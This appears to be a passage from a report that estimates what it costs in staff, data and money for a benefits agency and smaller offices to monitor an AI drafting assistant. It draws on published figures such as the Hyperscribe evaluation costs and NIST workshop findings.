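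The agency can test a remedy for over-reliance by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing how many errors each half catches in planted drafts. As in the test with different names, 100 planted drafts a week can reveal a 15-point difference in under four weeks, though it takes longer if caseworkers within a team behave alike. Both halves are equally exposed to chance, seasons and changes in the assistant, so the agency won't mistake an improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of the remedy.

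## Staff, data and money that monitoring takes

If a reviewer needs five minutes to grade a draft, grading the agency's weekly sample of 200 takes about 17 hours, a little under half of one full-time job. That is very little compared with the roughly 15,000 hours that 400 caseworkers work each week. But someone also has to join the records, draw the sample, interpret the results and decide what to do about them.

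Five minutes per draft may also be too short. The full check described earlier takes a caseworker six minutes and still misses a fifth of the errors. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted a set of medical test conversations for Japan, allowed each reviewing physician 15 minutes per case. At that pace, 200 drafts would take 50 hours. If the agency's reviewers keep to five minutes and miss a fifth of the errors, they will measure error rates of 3.2% before the drift and 4.8% after it, so the agency would still see the rise but underestimate the harm.

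### Four roles

A data engineer connects the assistant's log to the case-management system and the appeal records, and checks every week for missing entries. An analyst, preferably one trained in statistics, draws the sample, runs the charts and works out whether a bad week is likely to be more than chance. Reviewers grade the drafts. At the agency, these would be experienced caseworkers who know the current rules, so grading would leave them less time for claims.

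The fourth role is an owner who can restrict or stop the assistant. Hospitals tend to spread this responsibility across several groups. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of American hospitals that use predictive AI, meaning software that estimates risks such as readmission. A special committee was accountable for evaluating the software in 66% of these hospitals, department heads in 60%, and IT staff in 41%. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one group, and a quarter named four.

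Evaluating a system benefits from several points of view, but if four groups are accountable, it may be unclear who can switch it off outside working hours. Committees also work slowly. At UC Davis Health, experts in population health, equity and IT met bimonthly for two years to create and apply a method for reducing bias in predictive models, according to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive*. That pace may suit designing a method, but someone has to respond to an alarm within days. The agency should therefore name one owner and a deputy, neither of whom should be the manager whose success depends on the assistant's launch.

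### What the vendor can see and what the agency can see

The vendor knows when it changed the model, how the new version did in tests, and whether other customers have reported the same fault. It doesn't know the facts of a claim or whether an appeal succeeded. The agency does, but it can't inspect the model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them, and that privacy commitments to business customers can prevent the sharing of activity logs.

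The agency should measure the quality of the drafts and how caseworkers use them. Its contract should require the vendor to announce the dates of model changes, keep the previous version available for a few weeks, report known faults, and investigate examples that the agency sends. The agency can protect claimants' privacy by reproducing a fault with an invented claim. Even if the vendor says quality is stable, the agency still needs to check its own sample, because a new model can be better for most customers but worse at housing claims.

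Some deployers don't know who built their system. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of the increase may come from how people filled in the survey, since a similar share answered "don't know" to other questions that year.

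A deployer can't hand all responsibility to the vendor either. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) note that when care falls short, liability may extend beyond the clinician to both the developer and the institution that introduced the AI.

### What the Hyperscribe programme cost

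Canvas Medical, which makes patient-record software, has published detailed costs for evaluating its assistant Hyperscribe. The assistant listens to consultations and turns them into updates to the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested seven versions on 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations.

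Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good note should contain. For each case, two of them separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A language model then scored both notes against the rubric three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. A model could then apply the accepted rubrics to every new version of Hyperscribe without further work by clinicians.

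| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' work over five months | 919 hours |
| Preparing the 823 cases | $320 |
| Writing 823 rubrics with a language model | $14 |
| Producing and scoring about 57,000 notes | $25,000, or about $3,600 per version |
| One rubric by a clinician | 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50 |
| One rubric by a model | About $0.02 |

The computing cost $25,334 in total, excluding the clinicians' pay. A price of $29.50 for 17.7 minutes implies $100 an hour, so their 919 hours cost about $92,000, more than three times as much as the computing. The team used only 1,646 of the 3,108 rubrics that passed the test, so each rubric in use took just over half an hour of a clinician's time.

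The comparison between $29.50 and $0.02 isn't quite fair, because the team didn't put the model's rubrics through the same test. The companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), compares how the two kinds of rubric rank the same notes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the later versions, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. But in the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics had agreed more with each other than with the model's. The paper attributes the change partly to better rubrics from the model and partly to the notes, which had become so good that there was little left to rank. A deployer could reasonably use cheap rubrics to cover more cases, but it still needs some written by experts to check them against.

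The median score stayed at about 84% through the first four versions, which changed the prompts and the structure of the software. It rose from 83.3% to 94.7% in the fifth version, when the company switched to vendors' newer and better foundation models, the general-purpose models on which Hyperscribe runs. So the evaluation programme measured the largest gain but probably did not cause it. The measurements were still useful. For example, the company learned from them that it could send simpler steps to smaller models and cut running costs by 20% to 30% without a measurable loss of quality.

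Shah and colleagues also analysed 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments to 30%, while positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. Repairs to the software probably explain some of this change. When a clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, engineers traced the fault to vague instructions in one step. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition provider, and such complaints became rarer.

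But the study had no control group, so error reports could also have fallen because the models improved, clinicians learned how to use the product, or annoyed users stopped commenting. The numbers are also small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Canvas Medical paid for the study, and all of its authors either worked for the company or took part as clinicians.

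Most of the money went into testing new versions on a fixed set of past cases, much like a large probe set. The study therefore doesn't show what it costs to grade a live sample every week.

### Three budgets for the agency

The budgets below are invented. They assume that an hour of anyone's time costs €40, a draft from the assistant costs €0.30, and grading a draft with a model judge costs €0.05. The draft price is within the range of median task costs that *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports for a health system's assistant, which was $0.23 to $0.35 depending on the user's profession. The grading price is close to what the Hyperscribe figures imply, since they list $10,000 for scoring more than 216,000 combinations of a note and a rubric.

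| | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts graded by people each week | 50 | 200 | 600 |
| Reviewers, with a second grade for one draft in five | 5 hours a week | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Analyst | 4 hours | 15 hours | 38 hours |
| Data engineer | 2 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Owner | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Writing and answering 100 planted drafts | None | None | 20 hours |
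| Probes | 100 a week | 100 each working day | 400 each working day |
| Model judge | Probes only | Probes only | Probes and all 20,000 drafts |
| Staff, per year | €25,000 | €98,000 | €304,000 |
| Models, per year | €2,000 | €9,000 | €88,000 |
| Average time to detect a rise from 4% to 6% in the human grades | 9 weeks | 3⅓ weeks | 1½ weeks |

The detection times come from CUSUM charts with alarm levels of 3, 4 and 5, which give each programme a false alarm about every 14 to 19 months.

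The minimal programme would detect a large, lasting decline only after the assistant had produced about 3,600 extra bad drafts. It would usually miss a fault that lasts two or three weeks. It would also miss most changes in over-reliance, because the agency would need almost a year to find enough wrong drafts to measure the rate to within ten percentage points.

The middle programme would miss faults in rare types of claim. If the assistant started to get half of the drafts wrong for a benefit that makes up 1% of claims, it would produce 100 wrong drafts a week, but the sample would contain only two drafts of that type. The programme would also take about three months to detect a substantial rise in over-reliance, and years to compare how caseworkers treat small groups of claimants.

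In the full programme, the agency could sample more from rare types of claim, use the judge for early warnings, and vary the names in planted drafts. It could still miss a fault that affects 20 drafts a week, since a random sample of 600 would contain one such draft in a typical fortnight. It would also miss drafts that break a new rule if nobody has told the reviewers about that rule.

Suppose a rise from 4% to 6% happens once a year, and caseworkers miss half of the extra errors. The middle programme costs €80,000 a year more than the minimal one and prevents about 1,140 more wrong decisions, at €70 each. The full programme costs another €285,000. Even if it detected the rise immediately, it would prevent only about 665 more wrong decisions, at roughly €430 each. Faster detection is therefore a weak reason to buy the full programme. A better reason is that it measures things the middle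 one can't, but the agency can buy those measurements separately. For example, adding planted drafts to the middle programme would cost about €42,000 a year.

The full programme would cost more than the model that writes the drafts, for which the agency pays about €312,000 a year. But if each draft saves a caseworker 20 minutes, the assistant saves time worth almost €14 million a year, and the full programme would cost less than 3% of that.

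Reviewing time is the most uncertain cost. If a proper grade takes 15 minutes instead of five, the middle budget rises from €107,000 to about €190,000. Model costs matter less and, unlike the hourly cost of a caseworker, have been falling. They are likely to shrink further. *Explain Your Code* (2026), which describes a university course that used AI to examine students on their programs, cites an estimate that the price of a given level of model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

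### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, collects reasons organisations find monitoring programmes hard to set up. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a NIST AI consortium event. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.

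Several participants said thorough monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to review the results or when an AI agent works on long tasks. They said organisations may avoid it for this reason. Vendors have little reason to build it in unless customers will pay for it.

Participants also found it difficult to recruit qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Another complained that it can take months for a new employee to start or a simple study to get approval. An agency in that position might do better to train a few caseworkers as reviewers and hire a statistician for two days a week than to wait for one person who can do both jobs.

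Participants also lacked ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare the AI's output with. Dolin and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the correct answer is often late, expensive or unavailable. Correct answers are easier to establish at the benefits agency because written rules settle most of its decisions, but it still has to pay someone to apply them. Reviewing a weekly sample of 200 drafts would cost about €35,000 a year in reviewers' time and give the agency over 10,000 graded drafts, around 400 of them wrong.

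The study of users appears to be the most neglected area of monitoring. It made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues list more gaps for it than for any other kind of monitoring. The gaps include what users intend, how the AI changes their behaviour, and how people and AI influence each other over time. Organisations also make little use of the usage data they already collect. Asking users directly may not help much, since workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. An agency that copies common practice will therefore probably measure the AI's drafts but overlook the caseworkers who use them.

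The report contains no cost figures of its own. It records what practitioners said, mostly from notes taken at the meetings, so it shows which obstacles they see but not how large those obstacles are or how many organisations face them.

### How many organisations monitor

Most of the available figures come from American health care and concern predictive models. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from public approval documents for 692 devices, 62 of which included a prospective study for that purpose. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without mentioning it in these documents, so the true share of monitored devices could be higher.

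*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 16.7% reported a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance how it may alter the model. Such a plan is not surveillance, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show that monitoring has become more common.

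Hospitals report much more monitoring than appears in the manufacturers' documents. In the 2024 survey analysed by Chang and colleagues, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that reported none. The 58.1% figure given by Huang and colleagues comes from the same survey and matches the share for "all or most" models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

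These answers are probably too favourable. The person responsible for a hospital's IT usually filled in the survey, only about half the hospitals responded, and a hospital that looked at a model once after launch could presumably answer yes. The 18% who didn't know are also a bad sign, because the survey went to the person most likely to know.

Checks before launch seem more common. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of 25 health-system executives said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, although the methods ranged from formal tests to small pilots. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025) reports median AI governance funding of 4.2% of hospitals' combined 2026 budgets for IT, quality and safety. Only 22% of the 182 hospital leaders it surveyed were highly confident they could produce a complete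 audit trail within 30 days. The Black Book report is a market-research company's press release, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

### When the deployer is small

A small organisation may object that it can't afford this monitoring. Chang and colleagues found that medium-sized and large hospitals, and those in a larger group, were more likely to check their models for accuracy and bias. Brady and colleagues warn that the skills and computing power needed for AI are unevenly distributed, which could widen existing gaps in health care.

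Small deployers also have to grade a larger share of their drafts to detect the same change. A hypothetical town office with ten caseworkers and 500 drafts a week needs about 680 graded drafts to detect a rise from 4% to 6%, the same number as the agency. That is more than the office produces in a week, but only 3.4% of the agency's weekly drafts. If the office grades 25 drafts a week, it needs about 27 weeks, during which the assistant produces about 270 extra bad drafts. This is far fewer than at the agency, but the risk to each claimant is the same.

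The office can't match the agency's precision by itself, but it can still do some monitoring. Grading 25 drafts takes about two hours, while the assistant saves the office around 167 hours a week if each draft saves 20 minutes. In *Explain Your Code*, the AI examined students in 546 sittings for $747 in model fees. A teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system, and the instructor spent about six hours reviewing a sample of the recordings. Even a single course could therefore manage a sampled review. A small office is more likely to lack someone who can draw a random sample and interpret the result.

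Offices can share that person. Forty offices of this size produce as many drafts as the agency. If they use the same assistant and each grades five drafts a week, which takes 25 minutes, they have a weekly sample of 200. They could send only the grades and version numbers to a central analyst and keep the claimants' files in their own offices. FAMOS, the X-ray monitoring service described earlier, did something similar for two British hospital trusts. Pooling is good for detecting faults that all the offices share, such as a bad vendor update, but poor for detecting local ones. If a single office forgets to replace its March regulations, its five drafts will hardly affect the total.

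The vendor can do other tasks more cheaply than its customers can, such as running one set of probes for all of them and announcing every model change. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after launch. However, a vendor has a commercial interest in reporting good results, and it can't see whether caseworkers accept wrong drafts. The forty offices would have more influence if they negotiated these duties together.

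A small deployer can also concentrate on the decisions that could do the most harm. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether monitoring should depend on risk but didn't settle the question. The town office has a strong case for doing it this way. If 20 drafts a week would end someone's housing support, a second caseworker can check them all in two hours. At the 4% error rate, those drafts contain fewer than one error a week on average, which is too few to measure drift well. But the check can stop a wrong decision before the claimant loses a home. The office should still grade a few random drafts from the remaining 480, since a fault that begins with small payments may later spread to larger ones.

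If the office can't spare these few hours, it should use the assistant only for work that a caseworker would check completely anyway, such as adding up a claimant's bank statements with every entry shown.
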